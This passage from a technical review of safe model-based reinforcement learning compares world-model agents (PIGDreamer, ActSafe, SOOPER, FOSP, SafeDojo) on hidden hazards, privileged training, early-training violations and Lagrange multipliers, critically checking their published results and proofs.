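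In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. This created an estimation gap, because a colour camera can't measure temperature. The researchers trained one Dreamer-style world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recorded lifts. Inside each model they trained a safety filter, which overrides the robot's intended action when it predicts a violation. The intended action was always to leave the pan where it was. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, and the filter with only colour images failed to lift it in 17.

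To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. The camera showed spilled rice but not what was inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made this mistake once.

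Neither robot used a Lagrange multiplier. Both learned from recorded data, so the experiments don't measure violations during training. But the filters depend on a safety classifier that takes the latent state as input, much as a cost head does, so a Lagrangian agent could miss the same hazards.

In a simulated version of the wax task, a vehicle starts on a hot plate, and its burns become visible to the colour camera only after it drives off. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the plate, which prevented visible burns but let the vehicle overheat. With infrared images, the filter learned to drive the vehicle off in time. An agent that limits the cost it predicts from images could learn the same unsafe behaviour.

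### Measuring what an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues measure estimation gaps with mutual information. Let $Y$ be the safety label (safe or unsafe), $X$ the observation and $H$ the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The share of the uncertainty about safety that the observation removes is

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

A score of 0 means that the observation contains no information about safety, and 1 means that it fully determines safety. Since $H(Y \mid X)$ is hard to compute, they train a linear classifier on the encoder's output and use its cross-entropy loss instead. Apart from sampling error, this loss can't be lower than $H(Y \mid X)$, so the estimated score is a lower bound on the true score. A low estimate can therefore also mean that the encoder lost the information or that the classifier couldn't extract it.

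For the wax, colour images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. Accuracy understates this gap, at 87 percent for colour and 97 percent for infrared. If only one image in ten is unsafe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90 percent of the time but detects no unsafe images.

For the rice, colour images scored 0.96, because they clearly show a spill that has already happened. The score can't detect a prediction gap, so Kim and colleagues also roll the world model forward 16 steps without new observations and compare the predicted safety label with the real one. In the wax task, the camera-only model wrongly predicted a violation in 14.9 percent of these rollouts, compared with 0.4 percent for the model with infrared. In one case, it predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax, which may be why its filter rarely learned to lift. Missing information can make a model overestimate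 the danger, as here, or underestimate it, as with the full bottle.

### Two remedies and their price

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared images. Its mutual information score was still low, at 0.15, because the input contained no more information than before. Yet its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had apparently learned that lifting cools the wax, but it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, so its filter lifted the pan earlier than the filter with an infrared camera did, and at much more variable temperatures.

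For the rice, they did not change the model but changed the threshold at which the robot refuses to pour. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from the predictions the model made before 50 real spills, so that the robot would go ahead with at most about 12 percent of future pours that would spill. The threshold was a predicted probability of 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the one with touch. Both robots then spilled rice in 14 percent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the robot with touch poured in 60 percent of trials and the camera-only robot in 18 percent.

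This second remedy is hard to apply to an agent that is still learning. Setting the threshold requires dozens of real violations. The guarantee also depends on later situations resembling the ones used for calibration, but each policy update changes which situations the robot gets into.

### Hazards that the encoder drops

A hazard can also be visible in the image but missing from the latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained a world model on camera images of a ball in a maze with one movable block. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A safety filter on the model's latent state produced the same result for both scenes in every pair.

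Adding safety labels to the world model's training loss, which is roughly what SafeDreamer's cost head does, raised the share of pairs the filter got right from 0 to 10 percent. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels raised it to 86 percent. When all three filters were calibrated to accept about 2 percent of dangerous pushes, the filter with the separate encoder refused 16 percent of safe pushes, while the other two refused 30 and 32 percent.

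This is one maze and one kind of world model. The model had no decoder, so it had less reason to represent the block than SafeDreamer has to represent a vase it must reconstruct. Mootz and colleagues also point out a limit that applies to every encoder. If two situations produce the same observation, they produce the same latent state, and no amount of training on safety labels will separate them. (If the encoder has a memory, "observation" here means the whole history.)

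### Two world models, one of them privileged

PIGDreamer is meant for robots that train in a simulator or with extra sensors. Huang, Wang and colleagues presented it at ICML in July 2025. It builds on DreamerV3, and its privileged information $i_t$ varies by task. For a quadrotor, it includes the relative positions of hazards and the goal, the robot's velocity and orientation, and its last three actions. During training, the agent infers three latent states:

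$$\begin{aligned}
\text{from images:} \quad & s^-_t \sim q(s^-_t \mid \hat s^-_t, o_t) \\
\text{from images and privileged information:} \quad & s^*_t \sim q(s^*_t \mid \hat s^-_t, o_t, i_t) \\
\text{from privileged information:} \quad & s^+_t \sim q(s^+_t \mid \hat s^+_t, i_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\hat s^-_t$ and $\hat s^+_t$ are the predictions of two separate world models, which the paper calls naive and privileged. The combined state $s^*_t$, or oracle state, belongs to the naive model, whose decoder uses it to reconstruct both the image and the privileged information.

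An alignment loss, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $s^*_t$ and $s^-_t$, then brings the two states closer together. This pushes the image-based state to include whatever privileged information can be inferred from the images. Kim and colleagues' third wax model had to reconstruct the missing sensor's readings directly from images. Huang, Wang and colleagues argue that aligning with $s^*_t$ instead is more robust when too much of the privileged information can't be inferred from images.

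Alignment can't reveal to the policy what is behind a box. If a gremlin is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the images never reveal which, the state that best matches $s^*_t$ on average gives each side a probability of one half. That state is still useful, because a policy that has learned that gremlins may be behind the box can keep its distance.

The policy learns from joint imagined rollouts, which the paper calls twisted imagination:

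1. Start both world models from the same moment of replayed experience.
2. Let the policy choose an action from $s^-_t$ alone.
3. Advance both models with that action.
4. Predict the reward and cost using the privileged information.
5. Repeat until the rollout is 15 steps long.
6. Let the critics estimate all later reward and cost from $s^-_t$ and $s^+_t$ together.

The policy update uses SafeDreamer's augmented Lagrangian, including the stop-gradient on the returns that appears in its printed formula. The penalty can reflect a vase that the policy cannot detect. After training, the agent discards the privileged model and the critics and chooses actions from images.

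A possible weakness is that only the shared action links the two models during a rollout. If each model samples a gremlin's position separately, one can place it on the left and the other on the right. The policy would then incur a cost for an accident that doesn't match its imagined view.

### Results after 4 million steps

Huang, Wang and colleagues tested PIGDreamer on five camera tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with three training runs per task. After 4 million steps, it earned more reward overall than SafeDreamer and kept its costs near zero. LAMBDA earned about as much reward as PIGDreamer but broke the cost limit.

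The published figures don't all agree, though. One table compares PIGDreamer with an agent that copies a privileged teacher, and another compares it with model-free agents. The two give quite different results for PIGDreamer itself, shown here as reward with cost in parentheses:

| Task | Table with the teacher-copying agent | Table with model-free agents |
|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 17.4 (0.9) | 14.5 (4.2) |
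| PointButton1 | 6.0 (2.0) | 9.6 (12.5) |
| PointPush1 | 17.1 (1.2) | 15.6 (0.4) |
| RacecarGoal1 | 11.0 (1.2) | 18.2 (6.8) |

PIGDreamer's cost limit was 2, and its costs in the right-hand column exceed that on three of the four tasks. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The model-free agents in that table had a limit of 25, so their higher costs are weak evidence of which method is safer.

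The largest gain came on Guard, a separate benchmark, where PIGDreamer earned 136 percent more reward than SafeDreamer:

| Guard task | SafeDreamer, reward (cost) | PIGDreamer, reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, 8 hazards | 2.5 (1.0) | 14.2 (0.9) |
| Ant, 8 ghosts | 10.7 (0.9) | 15.8 (2.3) |
| Humanoid, 8 hazards | 0.3 (10.8) | 2.1 (10.6) |
| Average | 4.5 (4.2) | 10.7 (4.6) |

PIGDreamer's gain is entirely in reward, mostly from one task, and its average cost was slightly higher. Training took 28 percent longer than SafeDreamer's on Guard and 22 percent longer on Safety-Gymnasium, a modest increase for an agent with a second world model. Scaffolder, an earlier privileged agent that Huang, Wang and colleagues combined with a Lagrangian method, took 69 percent longer to train than SafeDreamer on Guard and earned less reward, so privileged information doesn't automatically help.

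Privileged information didn't help PIGDreamer on PointButton1 either, where SafeDreamer did about as well. Huang, Wang and colleagues also let an agent use the privileged information after training, and it did no better, so something other than missing information probably limited the agents' performance there.

In an ablation on Safety-Gymnasium, an agent with the privileged critics but no alignment loss was only marginally better than one with no privileged information, so most of the benefit seems to come from the better image-based state. Compared with nested latent imagination, another way of generating rollouts, twisted imagination earned more reward on PointGoal2 and CarGoal1 but less on RacecarGoal1. Both methods kept costs below 2.

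The paper states two metrics, average reward and average cost over ten evaluation episodes. It reports no cost rate, so the results can't show whether PIGDreamer has fewer accidents than SafeDreamer while it learns. Those accidents harm nobody if all the training happens in a simulator, but they matter if a real robot trains with extra sensors, the other use Huang, Wang and colleagues have in mind.

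### What the theorem compares

Huang, Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why privileged information helps. Let $b$ be the agent's belief, the probability it assigns to each possible state given its history. The theorem compares two values:

$$V_{\text{asym}}(b) = \sum_s b(s)\, V^*(s) \;\ge\; V_{\text{sym}}(b).$$

The left side of the inequality averages $V^*(s)$, the most reward that an agent can expect if it always knows the true state. The right side is the most reward that an agent can expect if it must act on its belief. The inequality is correct, but the PIGDreamer paper concludes from it that privileged training yields better policies, and this doesn't follow. Only an agent with full information could achieve the values on the left, and the trained PIGDreamer has only images.

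Suppose a robot must go through one of two closed doors, with a vase behind one of them. Going through the clear door earns 10. Going through the other earns nothing and incurs a cost of 1. Both arrangements are equally likely:

| | Robot knows where the vase is | Robot sees only the doors |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | 10 | 5 |
| Lowest expected cost | 0 | 0.5 |
| Highest expected cost | 1 | 0.5 |

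The theorem holds here, since 10 is at least 5. But no training method will let the second robot earn 10 on average, because it has to guess.

The left side is an old approximation. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, list it as an upper bound on what an agent with partial information can achieve. They note that it ignores partial observability, so actions that only gather information, such as looking behind a door, never appear worthwhile. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that a single update of this kind gives a value at least as high as those from the exact update and two tighter approximations.

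The claim about safety has a more serious problem. Huang, Wang and colleagues apply the same inequality to cost and conclude that agents without privileged information "tend to underestimate future safety risks". Their proof takes the maximum over actions, which makes sense for reward. For cost, the maximum gives the last row of the table, the cost of a robot that is trying to hit the vase. Such a robot does hit the vase more often if it knows where the vase is, but the goal is to train a robot that avoids it.

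An agent that minimises cost takes the minimum over actions, and the inequality reverses:

$$\sum_s b(s) \min_a Q_c(s,a) \;\le\; \min_a \sum_s b(s)\, Q_c(s,a),$$

where $Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected future cost of an action in a known state. The privileged estimate is now the lower one, at 0 against 0.5 in the example. If an image-based agent used it to judge its own risk, it would be the one underestimating.

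A constrained agent can accept more cost for more reward up to the limit, however, so knowing the state may bring more reward instead of less cost. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, computed policies for a small grid with unsafe cells and a limit of 0.692 on the discounted cost. When the agent knew its position, the best policy earned a reward of 4.16 at a cost of 0.692. When it had only noisy hints such as "near a hazard", the best policy they found earned 3.43 at a cost of 0.684. This second policy was more cautious and tended to keep to the edge of the grid. Both policies came from an exact model of the grid, so the result doesn't rule out underestimation by a learned model, as happened with the rice, but that would be a learning error, not a consequence of the theorem.

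### A better argument for privileged critics

PIGDreamer's critics estimate the future reward and cost of the current policy, which acts on images, rather than the value in the theorem. For a fixed policy, privileged information doesn't change the average estimate. If the robot always takes the left door, a critic given the state predicts a cost of 1 when the vase is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. The average is 0.5, the same as the correct prediction without the state.

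Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove this for a critic that receives both the true state and the policy's memory. The critic needs the memory because two histories can lead to the same state but make the policy act differently. Baisero and Amato showed in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) that the value of a state alone is therefore generally not well defined. PIGDreamer's critics come close to the sound design, since $s^-_t$ is the policy's memory and $s^+_t$ stands in for the true state. They don't match it exactly because the privileged information may leave out part of the state and both latent states come from learned models.

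Such critics should make learning faster. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, note that learning with and without privileged information leads to equivalent optimal policies in theory. They prove that, for critics that are linear in their inputs' features, access to the state removes an error that arises when different situations leave the agent with the same memory. An agent that learns faster could spend fewer steps behaving unsafely, so comparing PIGDreamer's and SafeDreamer's cost rates over equally long runs would test this argument more directly than comparing their final rewards.

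## ActSafe, FOSP and SafeDojo: reducing violations early in training

Learning faster shortens the dangerous period at the start of training but doesn't remove it. Until a cost model has been trained on some unsafe steps, it predicts almost no cost, so neither a multiplier based on predicted cost nor LAMBDA's pessimism has much effect. SPOWL took most of its unsafe steps in this early period.

Keeping an agent away from unsafe states during training can also keep it from learning to recognise them. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), agents learned which states were unsafe by asking a simulated user to label them. Some agents could ask only about states they had visited. They rarely visited unsafe ones during training, so they didn't learn to recognise them and frequently crashed after deployment. Another agent asked about synthetic trajectories instead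 and learned to recognise every unsafe state in the test data without visiting any.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) notes that an agent with no information about its environment cannot ensure zero violations while it explores, and therefore assumes that the agent starts with a safe policy. *DOPE* (2021) makes the same assumption, because whether a policy is safe depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know yet. The agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) relies on a user-supplied function that identifies safe states. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that some safe policy exists even if nobody knows it, but also gives a weaker guarantee, since it permits violations during exploration and limits only their total size.

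### ActSafe: exploring within a safe set

ActSafe comes from ETH Zurich, like LAMBDA, and the two share a lead author. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, start from at least one policy that they assume is safe and gradually add others. The idealised algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit a model of the dynamics to all the data so far, with a mean prediction and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$ for each state and action.
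2. Add to the safe set any policy that the model can now show to be safe.
3. Choose the policy in the safe set that should pass through the most uncertain states.
4. Run it for one episode, then return to step 1.

After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops seeking uncertainty and maximises reward within the safe set. It ignores the task reward until then because the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set, and an agent that only pursued reward might never collect the data needed to show that this policy is safe.

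A new policy $\pi$ joins the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in it satisfies

$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d.$$

$P_n(\pi')$ is the highest cost of $\pi'$ under any dynamics consistent with the data, and $D$ is an upper bound on how much more $\pi$ could cost than $\pi'$. Suppose the limit is 25 and the known safe policy $\pi'$ costs at most 15. The agent can then add any policy that could cost at most 10 more than $\pi'$ to the safe set. If more data lower the highest cost of $\pi'$ to 12, this margin grows to 13.

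### What the guarantee assumes

Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the limit. This guarantee covers the whole of training, and none of the Lagrangian agents has one like it. Besides the initial safe policy, the proof assumes Gaussian noise, a known cost function and dynamics of limited complexity, so that the true dynamics lie within the model's error bars. It also assumes that a small change in the state or action changes the cost and the next state by a proportionally small amount.

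The last assumption fails in Safety Gym, where the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard. Even where it holds, the safe set can grow very slowly. For two policies whose actions differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ at every step,

$$D = T\varepsilon \left( L_c + \frac{T C_{\max} L_f}{\sigma_w} \right),$$

where $T$ is the episode length, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost of a step, $\sigma_w$ the size of the noise, and $L_c$ and $L_f$ measure how sharply the cost and the dynamics can change. With 1,000 steps, noise of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, $D$ is about 10 million times $\varepsilon$. If the known safe policy has 10 units of cost to spare, a new policy may differ from it by only one millionth at each step. The number of exploratory episodes that the theorem requires also grows with at least the sixth power of the episode length.

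As and colleagues acknowledge that the idealised algorithm is difficult to implement. Their practical version drops $D$ and accepts any policy that stays within the limit under every plausible model. They argue that these policies form a subset of the original safe set, but this doesn't follow from the definitions, because a policy can pass the new test without resembling any known safe policy. The new test is still sound if the true dynamics are among the plausible ones, because the true cost then can't exceed the highest plausible cost.

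### Zero training cost with Gaussian processes

The first experiments used Gaussian processes, statistical models whose error bars are narrow near the data and wide elsewhere. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum without exceeding a speed limit and to swing up a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far from the centre. Each agent explored for ten episodes and then used its model to plan the swing-up.

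ActSafe incurred no safety cost while it explored. A version without pessimism, which planned with the model's mean prediction, violated the constraints, and so did OPAX, which explores without constraints. Because of its pessimism, ActSafe earned less reward than the other two in the final task.

ActSafe could avoid accidents here because it was given the cost function as a formula and only had to learn how the pendulum and cart move, which it could do in safe states. The Gaussian-process version has no Lagrange multiplier either. If the highest cost among several sampled trajectories exceeds the limit, it subtracts a penalty equal to the excess times a large fixed weight.

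### Camera images and a warm-up period

For camera input, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of recurrent state-space models. The disagreement between the models' predictions serves as the uncertainty $\sigma_n$. The agent adds it to the predicted cost:

$$\tilde J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t \big( c(s_t, a_t) + \rho \, \| \sigma_n(s_t, a_t) \| \big) \Big],$$

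where $\rho$ is a fixed weight that the designers tune. During the exploration stage, the same disagreement is also the reward. The agent therefore seeks out unfamiliar situations until their combined predicted cost and uncertainty use up its budget.

The guarantee doesn't apply to this version, because nothing ensures that the ensemble's disagreement covers its real errors. The camera agent also has no initial safe policy. It collects its own dangerous experience during a warm-up of 200,000 real steps in which violations aren't penalised. The warm-up is meant to represent data collection under supervision.

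According to As and colleagues, the warm-up is less than 5 percent of the data. Its share of the unsafe steps could be much larger. If the agent averaged 50 unsafe steps per episode during the warm-up, it would take 10,000 unsafe steps in total. Their cost limit of 25 per episode allows 120,000 over the remaining 4.8 million steps, so the warm-up would matter little. SafeDreamer's limit of 2 would allow only 9,600 over the same period, fewer than in the warm-up.

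After a warm-up shared by all four methods, ActSafe kept its cost within the limit far more consistently than LAMBDA, CPO and SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag on three Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot. Its reward was slightly lower than LAMBDA's. BSRP-Lag generally had higher costs and lower rewards than ActSafe and LAMBDA, although in SafeDreamer's own tests, where the cost limit was 2, it had lower costs and higher rewards than LAMBDA. The costs were measured on 50 sampled episodes after each round of training and appear only as curves, so the total number of violations isn't available.

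Like the earlier agent CERL, ActSafe enforces the camera constraint with a log barrier instead of a multiplier. In an ablation, As and colleagues restored LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian and kept everything else, including the warm-up. This version did not stay within the limit throughout learning and had many more unsafe episodes. Some of ActSafe's advantage over LAMBDA therefore comes from replacing the multiplier. The barrier's formal guarantee doesn't hold here, because it requires unbiased estimates of the cost and its gradient, which a learned model doesn't provide.

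Another experiment tested pessimism with camera input. The agent first practised for 300,000 steps in a simulated "safe" environment, then moved to one with different motor gearing and floor damping. After the change, it didn't always stay within its limit unless it used both pessimism and the log barrier. Pessimism sometimes lowered its reward. If the practice environment is a simulator, accidents early in training harm nobody.

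Restricting exploration can also make it more efficient. On a cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, ActSafe learned enough about the dynamics in 1 million exploratory steps. OPAX failed after 1 million and succeeded after 1.25 million, perhaps because it spent time in unsafe regions that the task didn't require.

### SOOPER and the value of a safe start

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, criticise ActSafe's exploratory stage for using real episodes on a policy unrelated to the task. Their agent, SOOPER, pursues reward and information together. It starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data and hands control back to that policy if the predicted cost gets too high.

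Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within its limit in every episode with high probability. The proof again assumes that the initial policy is safe, this time under all dynamics consistent with the agent's initial knowledge. If the simulator leaves out a way the real robot can skid, the proof no longer applies.

The experiments measured the highest average cost at any point in training, so earlier violations counted even if the final policy was good. SOOPER was the only agent that stayed within its cost limit on all five simulated tasks with altered dynamics. The baselines, including a primal-dual (Lagrangian) agent, started with the same cautious policy. Starting with a cautious policy apparently isn't enough if the agent then relies on a multiplier that rises only after a violation.

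SOOPER also stayed within its limit on a camera-based cart-and-pole task, where its model predicted the output of an image encoder pretrained on a similar task. In five runs on a real remote-controlled race car, it roughly doubled the reward of its initial policy while meeting the constraint throughout learning.

### FOSP: learning from recorded accidents

An agent that isn't given a safe policy can learn one from recordings that include accidents. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) first trains a world model and a policy offline, with no new interaction, then fine-tunes the policy in the real environment. The world model uses the DreamerV3 design with a cost head, as in SafeDreamer.

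The dataset for each simulated task contains 600 recorded episodes, 200 each from a trained SafeDreamer agent, a trained DreamerV3 agent with no constraint, and a random policy. Most of the dangerous experience came from the DreamerV3 agent, which first had to be trained for 1.5 million steps.

Offline, FOSP learns a function $u(s)$ that estimates the probability of a violation if the policy continues from state $s$. (The appendix prints the update rule for $u$ with the set of safe states where it needs the unsafe ones.) The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with a weight for each:

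$$w = (1 - u)\, e^{\beta A_r} + u \, e^{-\beta A_c}.$$

The advantages $A_r$ and $A_c$ measure how much more reward and cost an action leads to than the policy's average. With $\beta = 10$ and a violation probability of 0.1, an action with both advantages at 0.1 gets a weight of 2.48, and one with both at −0.1 gets 0.60, so the policy learns mostly from the more rewarding action. If the probability is 0.9, the weights are reversed and the policy learns mostly from the safer action. Imitation also keeps the policy close to actions in the data, where the model is more reliable.

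FOSP adds LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian penalty, with a limit of zero on predicted cost. Since cost can't be negative, the multiplier can rise but never fall. The penalty as printed in the paper depends only on recorded states, which the policy can't change, so it would add nothing to the policy's gradient. The code presumably differs from the paper, because replacing the augmented Lagrangian in an ablation made the agent comply less with the constraint.

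For fine-tuning, FOSP freezes the offline policy and trains a new one alongside it. Each policy proposes an action at every step, and the agent chooses between the two at random, with higher odds for the action that has the better score:

$$P(a_k) \propto \exp\!\Big( \frac{1}{\alpha} \Big[ \frac{Q_r(s, a_k)}{Q_r^{\max}} - \frac{Q_c(s, a_k)}{Q_c^{\max}} \Big] \Big).$$

$Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the critics' predictions of future reward and cost, and the denominators are the highest possible totals. The frozen policy is meant to prevent a burst of accidents when online learning begins. With the listed temperature $\alpha = 10$, however, the choice would be nearly random. The bracket stays roughly between −1 and 1, so even a perfect action would be chosen over the worst possible one only 55 percent of the time. If the code uses these settings, any protection comes from running the frozen policy about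 half the time, not from choosing the safer action.

### Violations during fine-tuning

Cao and colleagues trained FOSP offline for 1 million steps on five camera tasks, then fine-tuned it for 500,000. They also trained it online from scratch. The table gives the average cost per test episode:

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After 20,000 steps | After 100,000 | After 500,000 | From scratch, 500,000 |
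|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| PointButton1 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| PointPush1 | 18.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| CarGoal2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 2.1 |

Cost rose briefly on PointGoal1 but fell on the other tasks from the first measurement onward. If costs in training matched these test costs and each episode lasted 1,000 steps, the agent took roughly 320 unsafe steps on PointGoal1 and 2,300 on PointButton1 during fine-tuning. In the LAMBDA experiments, the model-free agents took nearly 30,000 unsafe steps in their first million on an older version of PointGoal1.

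The recorded accidents far outnumber these. The DreamerV3 agent in Cao and colleagues' comparison averaged about 85 unsafe steps per episode on PointGoal1. If the agent that supplied the data behaved similarly, its 200 recorded episodes contain about 17,000 unsafe steps, and its training would have caused more than 100,000. FOSP therefore reduces accidents overall only if the recordings already exist or several robots can share them.

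Most of the safety benefit seems to come from the offline data, not from FOSP's particular method. With the same offline data and fine-tuning, SafeDreamer ended with an average cost of 1.0, compared with 0.5 for FOSP. Almost all of that difference came from PointButton1. On the other four tasks, SafeDreamer averaged 0.13 and FOSP averaged 0.15. FOSP earned more reward on all five tasks, with an average of 16.2 compared with 12.5 for SafeDreamer.

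Cao and colleagues also varied the mix of safe and unsafe episodes in FOSP's training data on PointGoal2. Training only on safe episodes produced a policy with high reward and high cost. Those episodes contained no accidents, so the world model predicted zero cost everywhere and the policy ignored hazards. Training only on unsafe episodes made the policy so cautious that it failed at the task. In the 2019 experiments with labelled states, the safer-looking data set also produced the more dangerous agent.

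### FOSP on a robot arm

On a Franka robot arm, the task was to reach a target without touching obstacles, using a camera and the position of the arm's tip. Cao and colleagues recorded 200 movements by remote control, 50 of which touched an obstacle. They trained FOSP on these, then changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target or the number of obstacles. The table shows results over 20 tests per stage:

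| Unseen task | Collisions before | Collisions during fine-tuning | Collisions after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but the arm hit an obstacle 25 times in the 60 tests during fine-tuning. The table contradicts Cao and colleagues' claim elsewhere in the paper that FOSP can learn these tasks with zero violations. With only 20 tests per stage, the exact rates are uncertain.

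The experiment shows that recorded data can be too narrow to prevent collisions. The robot's data included collisions, but not with these obstacles, and it still collided in about half of its first attempts. In simulation, FOSP also struggled when the scene's appearance changed but the task did not, because it could no longer identify the hazards. Cao and colleagues add that the robot results are sensitive to the learning rate, so setup could require more trial runs.

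### SafeDojo: practising inside a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) describes a way to improve a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, without any real exploration. This policy practises inside a world model built from Wan 2.2, a video generator with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict what the camera will show after each group of eight robot actions.

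Two smaller networks evaluate the imagined attempts. One estimates from the predicted frames whether the robot has completed its task. The other, the safety head, takes the video model's current latent state and the next eight actions and predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, so even a short collision in a long attempt raises the cost noticeably.

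SafeDojo does use a Lagrange multiplier, here called $\eta$. The policy makes 16 imagined attempts at the same task, and each attempt $i$ gets a score from its reward $r_i$ and cost $c_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{std}(r)} - \eta \, \frac{c_i - \bar c}{\operatorname{std}(c)}, \qquad \eta \leftarrow \max\big(0, \; \eta + 0.05\,(\bar c - 0.2)\big).$$

The bars denote averages over the group. The policy becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring attempts. This is a constrained version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic because it compares attempts with each other.

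The limit of 0.2 allows an attempt with three steps of certain contact and no other risk, since its cost is 3/16, or about 0.19. Dividing by the spread within each group also removes information about how large the risks are. If half the attempts have a cost of 0.01 and half 0.02, the riskier half receives exactly the same penalty as it would with costs of 0.1 and 0.9.

All the dangerous experience comes from a simulator. For each set of four related tasks, the video model and the safety head trained on 1,500 simulated episodes, half of them with collisions. Training the policy required no further accidents. The designers compare these 750 unsafe episodes with the 4,282 that SafeVLA, a model-free agent with a safety constraint, accumulated while training for one of the task sets, 5.7 times as many. This is one of the few direct comparisons of how much unsafe experience agents need with and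 without a world model, but it covers a single training run and leaves out any surplus collision episodes that the designers may have discarded to get an even mixture.

### Safe success and collisions

SafeLIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects past obstacles. At Level I, the obstacles are near the target object, and at Level II, they are on the arm's path. All the agents trained on Level I only. Safe success means completing the task without a collision, and the collision-free rates below are averages of the published results for the 16 tasks at each level:

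| | Safe success, Level I | Collision-free, Level I | Safe success, Level II | Collision-free, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 72.8% | 49.6% | 73.8% |
| SafeVLA (no world model) | 45.0% | 71.3% | 49.5% | 75.9% |
| WMPO (world model, no constraint) | 44.9% | 64.4% | 46.1% | 68.3% |
| Initial policy | 39.0% | 63.9% | 43.4% | 70.6% |

SafeDojo clearly beat SafeVLA in safe success at Level I, mostly because it completed more tasks. The two collided about equally often at that level, and SafeVLA collided slightly less at Level II. The comparison with WMPO suggests that the safety constraint reduces collisions, since SafeDojo and WMPO both practise inside a world model, although they differ in other ways.

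Updating the multiplier had little effect. On one Level I task, removing the updates lowered safe success from 48 to 46 percent, while removing the safety head lowered it to 38 percent. The multiplier's starting value mattered much more. Safe success was 38 percent at 0.1, 58 percent at 0.2 and 26 percent at 0.6. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, which leaves little time to correct a bad starting value. At the chosen checkpoint, the average imagined cost was 0.101, about half the limit. At that cost, a multiplier of 0.2 would fall to zero in about 40 updates.

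The designers then tested the agents on two-armed and single-arm Franka tasks with a box in the way. They adapted SafeDojo to the real robots using 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no recordings of real accidents. SafeDojo completed the task safely in 70 percent of 50 trials, against 36 percent for SafeVLA and 22 percent for the better of the two unconstrained world-model agents. It had no violations on real hardware during training because it didn't explore there, but it touched the box in at least three of the trials afterwards.

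## How model errors reach the Lagrange multiplier

SafeDojo adjusts its multiplier based on the collisions that its safety head predicts inside a video model. If the head misses some collisions, the multiplier ends up too low. No real collision corrects it, because the robot doesn't act in the real world until training is over. When an agent explores a real environment while it learns, its multiplier can follow either the cost the model predicts or the cost the agent actually incurs.

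### Where the multiplier gets its cost

| Agent | The multiplier follows | Cost avoidance comes from |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Real episodes | Real steps |
| Safe SLAC | Real episodes | A cost critic trained on replayed steps |
| OSRP-Lag | Real episodes | A search over imagined rollouts |
| SPOWL | Five cost critics, averaged over replayed states | The same critics |
| LAMBDA | The highest of five imagined costs | The same imagined rollouts |
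| BSRP-Lag | The imagined cost in one model | The same imagined rollouts |

Model-free agents usually update the multiplier using costs from real episodes. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a library of such agents, describes one update per epoch, based on how far the cost of the current episodes exceeds the limit.

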